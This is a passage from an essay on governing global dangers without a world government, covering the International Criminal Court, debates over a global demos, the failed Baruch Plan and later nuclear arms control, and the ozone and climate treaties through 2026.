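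List and Koenig-Archibugi also admit that they treat governments as stand-ins for their peoples. Nobody held a world referendum, and the big international surveys had not explored the question in depth. This is a large assumption, because only about half of the world's states are democracies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and each country's vote in Rome counted the same whether it had a hundred thousand people or a billion.

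The United States and China voted against the treaty, and neither has joined the court. Nor have India and Russia. The court opened in 2002 and has convicted several Congolese militia leaders, so the agreement achieved something without the great powers. But their absence has also left the court vulnerable to pressure. In October 2026, the United States announced sanctions against the court in a dispute over whether it may try nationals of non-member states, including American troops (van den Berg, 2026, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*). Some governments had already objected to such trials in the 1990s, and decades of argument have not removed the objection.

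Earlier sanctions had already targeted the court's elected officials, according to the ICC's *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions*. Partly for that reason, the member states' bureau moved their 2026 assembly from New York to The Hague, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026). At that assembly, the 125 members unanimously approved terms for diplomatic contacts with the United States. They could evidently still decide things together, but their unanimity gave them no control over a powerful state that had never accepted the court's authority. A court can still try people from member states without such a state's participation, but a treaty against a pollutant would achieve much less if the pollutant's largest producers didn't join.

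### "No global demos, no global democracy"

Many sceptics would say the court's troubles were predictable, because the world's people are not a demos and cannot have a democracy until they are. Critics first made this argument about the European Union. Valentini distinguishes four versions of it in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*. She thinks an ideal is worth pursuing if it is desirable, nobody has shown it to be infeasible, and people can reach it without doing too much harm.

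One argument that global democracy is undesirable is that no decision applies to everyone. Valentini replies that border controls and international property rules constrain people everywhere, and that climate change affects everyone's important interests. The philosopher Thomas Christiano objects that climate change does not affect everyone equally, so equal votes would be unfair. Valentini answers that people's say should then be proportional to their stakes, and that nobody can reasonably deny that Bangladeshis have more at stake in climate policy than the British. That seems right, but it does not settle how many more votes Bangladeshis should have, and Goodin's worry about exaggeration applies once people bargain over the number.

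Valentini accepts the more modest claim that global democracy is infeasible now. She imagines a democratic world climate organisation that votes to hold polluters responsible, and therefore orders the United States to admit millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. She considers such a vote almost unthinkable today, and thinks the United States would probably refuse to comply anyway. The world's peoples do not trust one another enough, and not all of them are committed to basic individual rights.

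Other sceptics believe that this can never change. Some say that solidarity stops at the nation. Valentini doubts that large democracies depend on strong solidarity, and suggests that an unemployed Spaniard may feel closer to an unemployed American than to a Spanish banker. Others think the world is too diverse, but she points out that Canada and India are diverse democracies, and that a demos needs to agree only on some fundamentals. World politics might also be too complicated for voters to follow, but so is national politics, where parties help by summarising the information, and global parties could do the same.

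She does not claim to have shown how a global demos would come about, and she thinks she does not need to. When slavery was normal, nobody could have proved that a society without it was feasible, yet abolition was worth pursuing. This is a good reason not to give up on an ideal, but it is less useful to people who face a danger within the next few decades, because they need to know what will work in time.

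Valentini builds the remaining version from remarks by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. If people become a demos only by struggling together against a despot, then a global demos would first require a global despot, and it would not be worth that. This resembles the belief that every "us" needs a "them", except that the enemy here is a ruler. Valentini replies that a global demos could form in other ways. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that separate communities have repeatedly accepted a common government because they feared violence among themselves, and nuclear weapons might have the same effect on a larger scale. Or people might gradually democratise the bodies that already regulate trade, finance and the environment.

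### A people also needs institutions

Even a united world public would need some means of carrying out its decisions. In *Democratizing Global 'Bodies Politic'*, Macdonald calls this "public power" and compares a democracy to a person. The people, or demos, are like the mind, which decides, and the institutions with the staff, money and expertise to act are like the body. She thinks theorists have concentrated on the mind. The International Criminal Court illustrates the difference between deciding and acting. Its judges can order arrests, but it has no police force and must rely on governments to carry them out.

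Macdonald doubts that a demos could solve large and complex problems by voting to create the institutions it needs. The voters would have to understand the causes of the problem, design an organisation that could deal with it, and know how to create that organisation. Rousseau saw the same difficulty and resorted to an almost divine lawgiver.

Macdonald argues that, historically, the institutions have often come first. In an example she takes from the American philosopher John Dewey, twelfth-century English kings expanded their own courts and weakened local ones to gain revenue and power, and the royal courts later came to serve the public. Macdonald expects something similar beyond the state, where people affected by an international organisation, a company or a supply chain could organise to gain control of it. Each person would then belong to several overlapping demoi, one for each powerful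 institution in her life, and there might never be a single demos of humanity.

She acknowledges that elections may be unworkable where membership keeps changing and stakes are very uneven, and that with so many separate bodies, some problems would be handled by none of them and nobody would know whom to blame. Those gaps could be serious for a diffuse risk. Her approach works best when some organisation already has the power to reduce the danger and the people in danger can take control of that organisation. Where none exists, someone must build it before they can control it.

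## Nuclear weapons: the plan for international control and its failure

In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, governments tried to build such an organisation to control it. In one respect this should have been easier than stopping climate change, because the United States and the Soviet Union, like Hume's two neighbours, each knew that the project would fail without them. They failed anyway, for reasons that had little to do with free-riding.

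Scientists had seen the danger first. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, a year before the first test, and urged them to tell the Soviets about the bomb and start negotiating. Neither did. On 15 November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada issued a joint declaration in favour of international control. They gave three reasons: the bomb was more destructive than any earlier weapon, there was no adequate defence against it, and no country could keep a monopoly on it. They added that no safeguards would by themselves stop a country bent on aggression. In December the Soviet government agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946.

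### An authority instead of inspectors

Five consultants to the State Department developed the American plan in seven weeks. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, chaired the group, which also included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. They set out the plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report after Lilienthal and the diplomat Dean Acheson, whose committee had appointed them.

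The consultants first considered and unanimously rejected the obvious plan, under which countries would promise not to make bombs and let inspectors check. A country that makes nuclear fuel for power stations takes most of the same steps as one that makes bombs, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, checking people as well as instruments. Few good scientists would want such a dreary job, and those who took it might not recognise a factory that used a principle they had never heard of. Local people would resent foreigners prying into their mines and laboratories, and the consultants thought Americans would resent it as much as anyone. Worst of all, a government that suspected its rival of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat first.

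The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should do the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made material for bombs, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the safer work under licence, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine or running small research reactors.

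This would make cheating much easier to spot. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to work out whether its ore was going to peaceful uses. The Authority's scientists would also know as much about atomic energy as anyone trying to deceive them. The idea depended on the fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium, and on the belief that rich deposits were rare.

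The consultants planned for failure too. The Authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others could seize theirs. Nobody would have bombs ready for a surprise attack, and everyone would have some warning. But the consultants also thought they could "denature" nuclear fuel so that it was very hard to use in a bomb, which Zaidi and Dafoe say is not possible. Safe work was therefore harder to separate from dangerous work than the consultants hoped.

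### Baruch's veto and Gromyko's deadline

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. In his speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told the delegates that they represented the peoples of the world as well as their governments. No people had asked him to represent them, but others also claimed to represent the peoples of the world.

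Baruch kept the Authority but left more room for private mining companies. He added that violators would face swift and certain punishment, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only after the system of control was working. Carnegie Endowment (2005) specifies that the American stockpile would go once the Authority could ensure that no other country was able to build a bomb.

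Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, all thought the fight over the veto was pointless. Punishing a great power would mean war, and Wallace observed that the other countries could declare war on a violator whatever the Security Council decided. They were probably right. The demand also made agreement harder, because the veto protected the Soviet Union in an organisation where the Americans could usually count on a majority. Baruch had made so much of the issue in public that he could hardly give way.

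Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. Only the United States had any. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. *SOVIET'S PROPOSAL*, a newspaper report from that summer in Papers Past, reports that the Dutch delegate replied by recounting failed bans on methods of war, including the poisoning of wells.

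The talks went on for the rest of the year. Documents from Stalin's files, discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that a Soviet scientific adviser complained in October that his side seemed to oppose any kind of verification. In November Stalin approved a call for international inspection, but placed it within the Security Council, where he had a veto. At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was effectively finished because the Soviets could veto it in the Security Council. Unlike the majority in Rome that created a criminal court without the great powers half a century later, the majority in 1946 could not create an authority over the world's uranium without the Soviet Union, which had the most reason to want uranium.

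### Who gives up what first

Suppose that both governments had sincerely wanted the Authority. They would still have had to decide who gave up what first.

The United States had bombs, factories and know-how, while the Soviet Union had secrets, mainly about its uranium supply and its scientists' progress. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of raw materials. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviets had only two cards, and the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. If the Americans then walked away, they would still have their bombs, but the Soviets could not take their information back. Gromyko's sequence put the risk on the Americans instead, because they would destroy their bombs within months and then have to trust that nobody was secretly building any.

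Smaller stages would have reduced what each side could lose at once, but at almost every stage one side would still have been worse off than the other if the plan collapsed. The consultants knew this but set it aside, writing that the order of the steps might decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked once it was running. That was true, but it was little help to a government that had to take the first step. They also assured American readers that the United States would still be ahead if the plan failed halfway, from which a Soviet reader could conclude that the Soviet Union would be behind.

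More inspection would not have resolved the disagreement, because inspectors with enough access to convince the Americans that there was no hidden Soviet factory would also have learned where to bomb the factories that did exist. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. In January 1952 the Soviets proposed starting the ban and the controls at the same time, according to a declassified American chronology published by ICAAD, an advocacy group. But they still wanted to limit what the controllers could do, and by then they had their own bomb.

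Barrett's model leaves out this problem because it assumes that countries always keep their promises. In 1946, each government feared that the other would break its promise and that its own country might not survive the breach.

Neither side was very sincere. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials wanted the bomb to defend Europe and expected their monopoly to last for years. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by the middle of 1946 the American government was negotiating only for propaganda. They conclude that the plan failed for several reasons, any one of which was sufficient, and I think a cleverer timetable would not have saved it.

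### The campaign for a world government

Some people thought the plan did not go far enough. In his bestseller *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), the publisher Emery Reves argued that sovereign states would always fight and that only a common law over all of them could stop it. Albert Einstein recommended the book. In 1947 several American groups merged to form the United World Federalists, led by Cord Meyer, a young Marine veteran. Two years later more than a hundred members of Congress, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, sponsored a resolution to make a world federation a fundamental aim of American foreign policy. In Paris, thousands of people went to hear Garry Davis, a former American bomber pilot who had given up his citizenship and declared himself a citizen of the world.

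The campaigners disagreed about how much government the world needed. Meyer's organisation mostly wanted a stronger United Nations with power over armaments and little else. A committee at the University of Chicago drafted a world constitution because its members thought nobody would accept a world police force without some promise of justice.

Outsiders doubted that either could work. When Einstein appealed for a world government in 1947, four leading Soviet scientists replied that it would serve American capitalists who wanted to rule the world. Their argument resembles Schmitt's. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr objected in 1949 that a government cannot create the community it needs. He said that fear of a common enemy had united many peoples, but he knew of none that had formed a community because they feared one another. World federalists cited the American states, which had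 accepted a common constitution in 1787. Niebuhr answered that those states had already fought a war together. Deudney, whose argument Valentini uses, thinks fear of one another can be enough, so he and Niebuhr disagree about what history shows and about what might happen next.

The movement faded quickly after the Korean War began in 1950. Anti-communists attacked it as disloyal, and several American states withdrew resolutions they had passed in its favour. Meyer joined the CIA in 1951. The campaign's deeper weakness, present from the start, was that nobody could openly organise such a movement in Moscow. Its supporters could lobby Congress or fill a hall in Paris, but the public they mobilised covered only part of the world and could put pressure on only one of the two governments that mattered most.

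### The nuclear realists

A few writers kept working on the problem. Rens van Munster and Casper Sylvest later called four of them "nuclear realists" (recounted in Lewis-Jones 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*). Realists in international politics usually think states must look after their own survival. These four also began with survival, but concluded that states could no longer provide it.

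John Herz, a German-born political scientist, made the most straightforward argument. People had accepted the authority of states because defended borders protected them, but bombers and missiles could now fly over any border. He had already described the "security dilemma", in which a country that arms itself for protection frightens its neighbours into arming too. Herz hoped that governments would learn to see their own interests as part of humanity's, and would keep the peace through more modest agreements until then.

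The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted a world government, and in the late 1940s he suggested that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. In such a war, one state would have been fighting in humanity's name, as Schmitt had warned. Once both sides had hydrogen bombs, Russell turned to disarmament instead. In a 1955 manifesto, he and Einstein asked people to think of themselves as members of a species rather than of a nation.

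Günther Anders, a German philosopher, thought that people could now make things whose effects they could not imagine. Nobody can picture killing a million people, though a pilot can picture killing one. Arendt and Beck doubted how much fear could achieve, but Anders thought people were not frightened enough and had a duty to stretch their imaginations until they were.

Lewis Mumford, an American historian of technology, blamed a civilisation that had handed its decisions to experts and machines. In 1946 he called the men in charge of the bomb madmen and demanded that they stop making it. He thought new international institutions would not be enough if the same habits of mind survived inside them.

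All four described the danger more convincingly than a way out of it. Herz and Russell relied on governments to act against their habits, and Anders and Mumford relied on almost everyone to do so. Lewis-Jones, who defends a modern version of their view called "existential security", accepts that it can succeed only if states come to see humanity's survival as part of their own national security.

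### Why the claim made for humanity lost

Political scientists use "securitisation" for presenting something as a threat to survival, so that people will accept exceptional measures against it. Macrosecuritisation does this on behalf of a larger group, such as humanity. The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that it often fails, even when the threat is real, because claims made for humanity compete with claims made for the nation, and the national claims win when the great powers are rivals. American officials could see the bomb as a reason to share control with the Soviets or to stay ahead of them, and the more they distrusted Stalin, the more they favoured staying ahead.

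The events of 1946 fit this account well. Even the Acheson committee was told to find safeguards that would "protect this Government". But rivalry does not always prevent agreement. In 1968, during the Vietnam War, the two superpowers jointly promoted a treaty to stop other countries from getting the bomb, because it suited them both. Sears's theory works best when protecting humanity would require a great power to give up an advantage over its rival.

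It also does less to explain why nuclear weapons have outlasted several periods of better relations. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears to address this. In the 1940s, people did not yet agree on how dangerous the bomb was. Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people understood the danger, governments had built their armed forces and alliances around the weapon, which made it much harder to remove.

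The article's second explanation is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but would make the next one far worse. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. A president with a four-year term faces a risk of about 4 percent. Over a century the risk is 63 percent, and over three centuries it is 95 percent. Each generation may find the gamble acceptable, since it enjoys most of the benefits while other countries and later generations bear much of the risk. Surveys suggest that few people make this calculation deliberately. Many Americans and Russians have thought that a nuclear war might well kill them, but they see it as a distant problem that they can do nothing about.

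*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) offers a rival explanation, based on how states think about time. Warning that the bomb could end humanity implies that human history may be short, but the system of sovereign states rests on the assumption that history will continue indefinitely. People who warn of extinction therefore end up attacking the system itself, and officials who work within it learn to treat the danger as something humanity can live with forever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov call this "eternalizing" the threat, and find it both in the talks of the 1940s and in the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992.

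If Sears is right, governments should do much better when rivalry eases. If Uchaev and Kvartalnov are right, they should stop short of abolition even then. The end of the Cold War gives some support to both explanations, because Washington and Moscow made enormous cuts but kept enough weapons to destroy each other. But lock-in would also explain why they kept those weapons, without assuming that officials have any particular view of time. I put more weight on rivalry in explaining the failure in 1946 and on lock-in in explaining the decades since.

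### What governments agreed instead

The first success concerned a hazard much like those Beck later described. Nuclear tests in the 1950s scattered radioactive strontium, which nobody could see or taste, and scientists in St. Louis found it in baby teeth. Protests spread across many countries. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, because they could not agree on inspections. The Americans had wanted at least seven a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev had offered no more than three. Public pressure had helped to end the fallout from their tests, but the arms race continued with underground tests. A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear tests, but it has never come into force because the United States, China and others have not ratified it.

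The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has 191 parties. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and five countries that already had them promise to pursue disarmament. International inspectors check plants run by national governments, which is largely the arrangement the consultants of 1946 thought hopeless. They were partly right, since Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors in the 1980s. But Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, and today there are nine. The treaty avoided the sequencing problem by setting no date for the countries with bombs to give them up, which made agreement possible but has annoyed the other countries ever since.

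The superpowers also limited their own arsenals. Satellites let each side count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors, and since both had thousands of warheads, either could give up a few first without becoming defenceless. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, credit a series of treaties between Washington and Moscow for the American and Russian cuts since the Cold War, though the collapse of the Soviet Union surely helped.

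Countries without nuclear weapons eventually tried to ban them without the nuclear powers. In 2017, 122 of these countries voted for a treaty that bans the weapons altogether. More than seventy countries have joined it, none of them with nuclear weapons. The treaty lets governments and campaigners state a claim on behalf of humanity in legal form, but it has not eliminated any warheads.

### After New START

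The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons was New START, which allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, according to the Kyiv Independent. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without such limits for the first time in decades, Sobhan (2026) reported in *New START*. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but later turned it down. His officials wanted a treaty that included China. A week after the expiry, Russia said it would still observe the limits if the United States did, Wolf (2026) reported. Either government could abandon the limits at any time, and neither has inspectors in the other's bases to check compliance.

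The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also in trouble. Its members meet about every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time running. The conference president had produced four drafts, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) identifies a paragraph on Iran's nuclear programme as the main obstacle and reports that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on improving the review procedure. The president called the result "disastrous for this regime", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The treaty remains in force, but any member can block agreement at its review conferences, which makes them poorly suited to settling disputes between the most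 powerful members.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), but they announced no steps towards limits. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, points out in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries have held a similar dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, and that it has produced nothing tangible on disarmament. The day after the meeting, Russia's deputy foreign minister said there were no grounds to speak of renewed arms control talks, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026).

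That morning Trump had told Fox News that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons. He said the Chinese had asked whether the United States would first get rid of 2,000 of its own.

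## The ozone layer and the climate

Protecting the atmosphere lacks the worst difficulty of nuclear disarmament, which is that a government that scraps its missiles first may be attacked by its rival. Banning spray cans first carries no such risk, though governments are still tempted to free-ride. Governments have tried twice to stop global damage to the atmosphere. In both cases, useful products released gases into air that every country shares, scientists warned of the danger, and governments signed treaties. Countries have almost stopped making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but they emit about as much greenhouse gas as they ever have.

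### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, asked what became of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe to have in a kitchen. Molina and Rowland reasoned that this would also keep them from breaking down until they drifted up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. A chlorine atom is not used up when it destroys an ozone molecule, so it can destroy thousands more.

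Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, and manufacturers attacked the hypothesis that CFCs would cause it. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans anyway. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Most other countries did little, and the use of CFCs in cooling and foam kept growing.

In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. A NASA satellite had recorded similar values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. Models had predicted only a slow thinning of a few percent. According to NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, the hole forms because a ring of wind around the continent traps frigid air in which clouds form, and chlorine reacts with the cloud particles in ways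 that allow it to destroy ozone.

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, a few weeks before scientists announced the measurements that tied the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine. The treaty at first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, which would not have been enough to close the hole.

### Why countries joined and stayed

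A small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Governments regulated these producers and did not have to persuade the hundreds of millions of people who owned refrigerators. When those people bought a new refrigerator, it contained a different gas. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

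The American government also had an unusually favourable estimate of what a treaty would do for its own citizens. The Environmental Protection Agency gave the following figures, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties carry out the protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Only the US carries it out | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths among Americans, many of them far in the future, so the total depends heavily on how one values a life and discounts later decades. But even if the agency had overestimated the benefit sixtyfold, the benefit of acting alone would still have exceeded the cost. In Barrett's example with 100 countries, each country's effort cost it 3.5 times what it got back from that effort. For United States action on CFCs, the ratio was about 0.015. The United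 States had no reason to free-ride, though it had good reason to want every other country to act too, since that would make its benefit 2.6 times as large.

Countries where few people yet owned a refrigerator were less willing to give up CFCs, which were cheap, and factories could move to any country that stayed outside the treaty. The protocol therefore barred its members from buying CFCs from non-members and, later, from selling CFCs to them. Members also could not import refrigerators and other goods containing CFCs from non-members.

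A small extension of the 100-country example shows how this changes the decision to join. A country that stayed out while the others made the effort was 2.5 better off than if it had joined. Suppose that members stop trading certain goods with outsiders, and that each broken trade link leaves both sides 0.1 worse off.

- If all 99 other countries are members, the last one loses 9.9 in trade by staying out and saves only 2.5, so it joins.
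- If only 10 others are members, a country that joins pays 2.5 for the effort and loses 8.9 in trade with the 89 outsiders, which makes 11.4. Staying out costs it 1, so it stays out.
- With 62 other members, joining and staying out both cost 6.2. Once membership passes that point, every remaining country does better inside, and each new member makes the case stronger for the rest.

Limits on trade with non-members can thus lead countries that would otherwise leave the work to others to want to do what most others do. They work only if the treaty starts with enough members. The protocol was to take effect once at least eleven parties, with two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it. The threat to limit trade was also credible, unlike a threat to abandon the whole treaty if a country left, because limiting trade protected the members. Without the limits,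 their own bans would have driven production abroad. South Korea, which exported goods containing CFCs, joined in 1992.

Trade limits alone might have looked like bullying by the countries that had caused the problem. China and India refused to join the treaty until rich countries agreed in 1990 to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The new Multilateral Fund started with 160 million dollars for three years, plus up to 80 million more if large developing countries joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten more years to meet each target. In November 2026 the parties agreed on 695 million dollars for the fund over the next three years, including 335 million left over from earlier periods, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

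The parties could also revise the treaty without negotiating a new one. A two-thirds majority can tighten the timetable for any chemical the treaty already covers, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones. The new timetable then binds every party without ratification. In practice the parties have always reached consensus, but a country that objects knows it could be outvoted. By 1992 they had turned the original halving of CFCs into a ban in industrial countries from 1996. They extended the treaty to further chemicals by amendment, which does need ratification.

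No international body inspects refrigerator factories, so compliance has depended partly on scientists who measure the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. The atmosphere now also contains more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reports can explain. At their 2026 meeting the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged governments to share data voluntarily. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations, most of which would be in the global South, or on better tools against illegal trade.

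### A slow repair

The parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, by the secretariat's count. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs released decades ago are still in the air. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 scientific assessment projects a return to 1980 ozone levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

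The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to this trend. WMO (2026) found that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the difference to an unusually strong ring of winds and still expects recovery later this century. If the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000, the 2026 hole could have been up to two million square miles larger.

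The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because the negotiators expected this use to decline and thought only 0.5 percent would leak. Instead, the use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent leaks, according to a *Nature Communications* study summarised in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. The parties discussed the exemption in November 2025 but postponed a decision, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

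### From Kyoto's targets to Paris's pledges

In 1992, governments agreed on a framework convention to prevent dangerous climate change. Five years later, in Kyoto, they tried to repeat what had worked for ozone. Industrial countries accepted binding targets to bring their average emissions for 2008 to 2012 about 5 percent below the 1990 level, while developing countries, including China, did not yet accept any.

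Like the Montreal Protocol, the Kyoto Protocol set targets, but it lacked the measures that had made countries join and stay. It did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the following period, but it could avoid the penalty by refusing a target for that period or by leaving. The US Senate had already resolved by 95 votes to 0 not to approve a treaty that exempted developing countries, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011. World emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

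The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated targets with a method diplomats call pledge and review. Each government decides how much to cut and files a pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution. Every five years it must file a new pledge, which is supposed to be more ambitious than the last. It reports its progress, and outside experts examine the report. Every five years the parties also compare the sum of their efforts with their common goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C. A government has a legal duty to make a pledge and to take measures towards it, but not to achieve it. The compliance committee cannot punish anyone.

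This allowed nearly every country to join, including those that would never have accepted a target set by others. The agreement's designers hoped that governments would be ashamed to lag behind and would promise more as they saw others deliver. In a study published in 2016, Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested that hope with a laboratory game in which players paid into a fund to avert a shared loss. When players could review one another's pledges, they promised more, but their payments rose little if at all. The game may understate the effect of review, because real governments also face voters and journalists, but its result resembles what has happened since.

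### Pledged cuts and necessary cuts

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges with the goal every year in its *Emissions Gap Report*. World emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024. In the October 2026 edition, UNEP concluded that the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C without first exceeding it by a significant margin. On the best remaining path, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100, with about an even chance of success.

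That path requires emissions to fall by 18 percent by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035, compared with 2025. If governments carried out all their pledges, emissions would fall by 5 to 8 percent by 2030 and 11 to 15 percent by 2035. Spread evenly over the ten years to 2035, the necessary cut is nearly 6 percent a year, somewhat more than the drop in 2020 during the pandemic, while the pledged cut is 1.2 to 1.6 percent a year. Since 2016, emissions have risen by an average of 0.8 percent a year.

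If countries fully delivered their pledges, including those that depend on outside help, emissions in 2035 would still be about 16 billion tonnes above the path back to 1.5°C and 6 billion tonnes above a path that stays below 2°C, according to the UNEP text in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The 1.5°C gap would have been 25 billion tonnes if UNEP had kept the scenario from its previous report. UNEP replaced that scenario because it assumed that steep cuts had begun in 2020.

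Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that governments' pledges would lead to 2.6°C of warming by the end of the century, and current policies to 2.8°C. So governments are not on course to keep even these pledges, which fall far short of their own goal. Climate Action Tracker, an independent group, gives nearly the same figures, 2.6°C and 2.7°C, in *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), and finds that progress has essentially stalled for five years.

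There has been progress since the Paris Agreement of 2015. The policies in force that year were projected to lead to well over 3°C of warming. Solar and wind power have since grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. It is hard to determine how much of this progress the agreement caused, because cheaper solar panels would have appealed to governments anyway.

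### The court, the American withdrawal and Antalya

In 2019 a group of law students from Pacific islands began campaigning for a ruling from the International Court of Justice, the UN court that handles disputes between states. The government of Vanuatu took up their idea and persuaded the General Assembly to ask the court what international law requires of states on climate change. The judges gave a unanimous advisory opinion on 23 July 2025.

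The judges held that a government's pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing to the 1.5°C goal. Apart from any treaty, states have a duty under customary law to take care that activities under their control do not seriously harm the climate. A state may breach this duty by failing to regulate companies, or by licensing and subsidising fossil fuels, and it may have to compensate the states it has injured. The judges accepted that many states contribute to the damage, the problem Beck had described as everyone being "cause and effect", but held that each state can still be responsible for its own part.

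The opinion is not binding, though national judges can draw on it. It gives Vanuatu a legal claim where it previously had a moral one, but no way to enforce it. The court can decide a case between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and the Security Council, where five members have vetoes, is responsible for enforcing its judgments.

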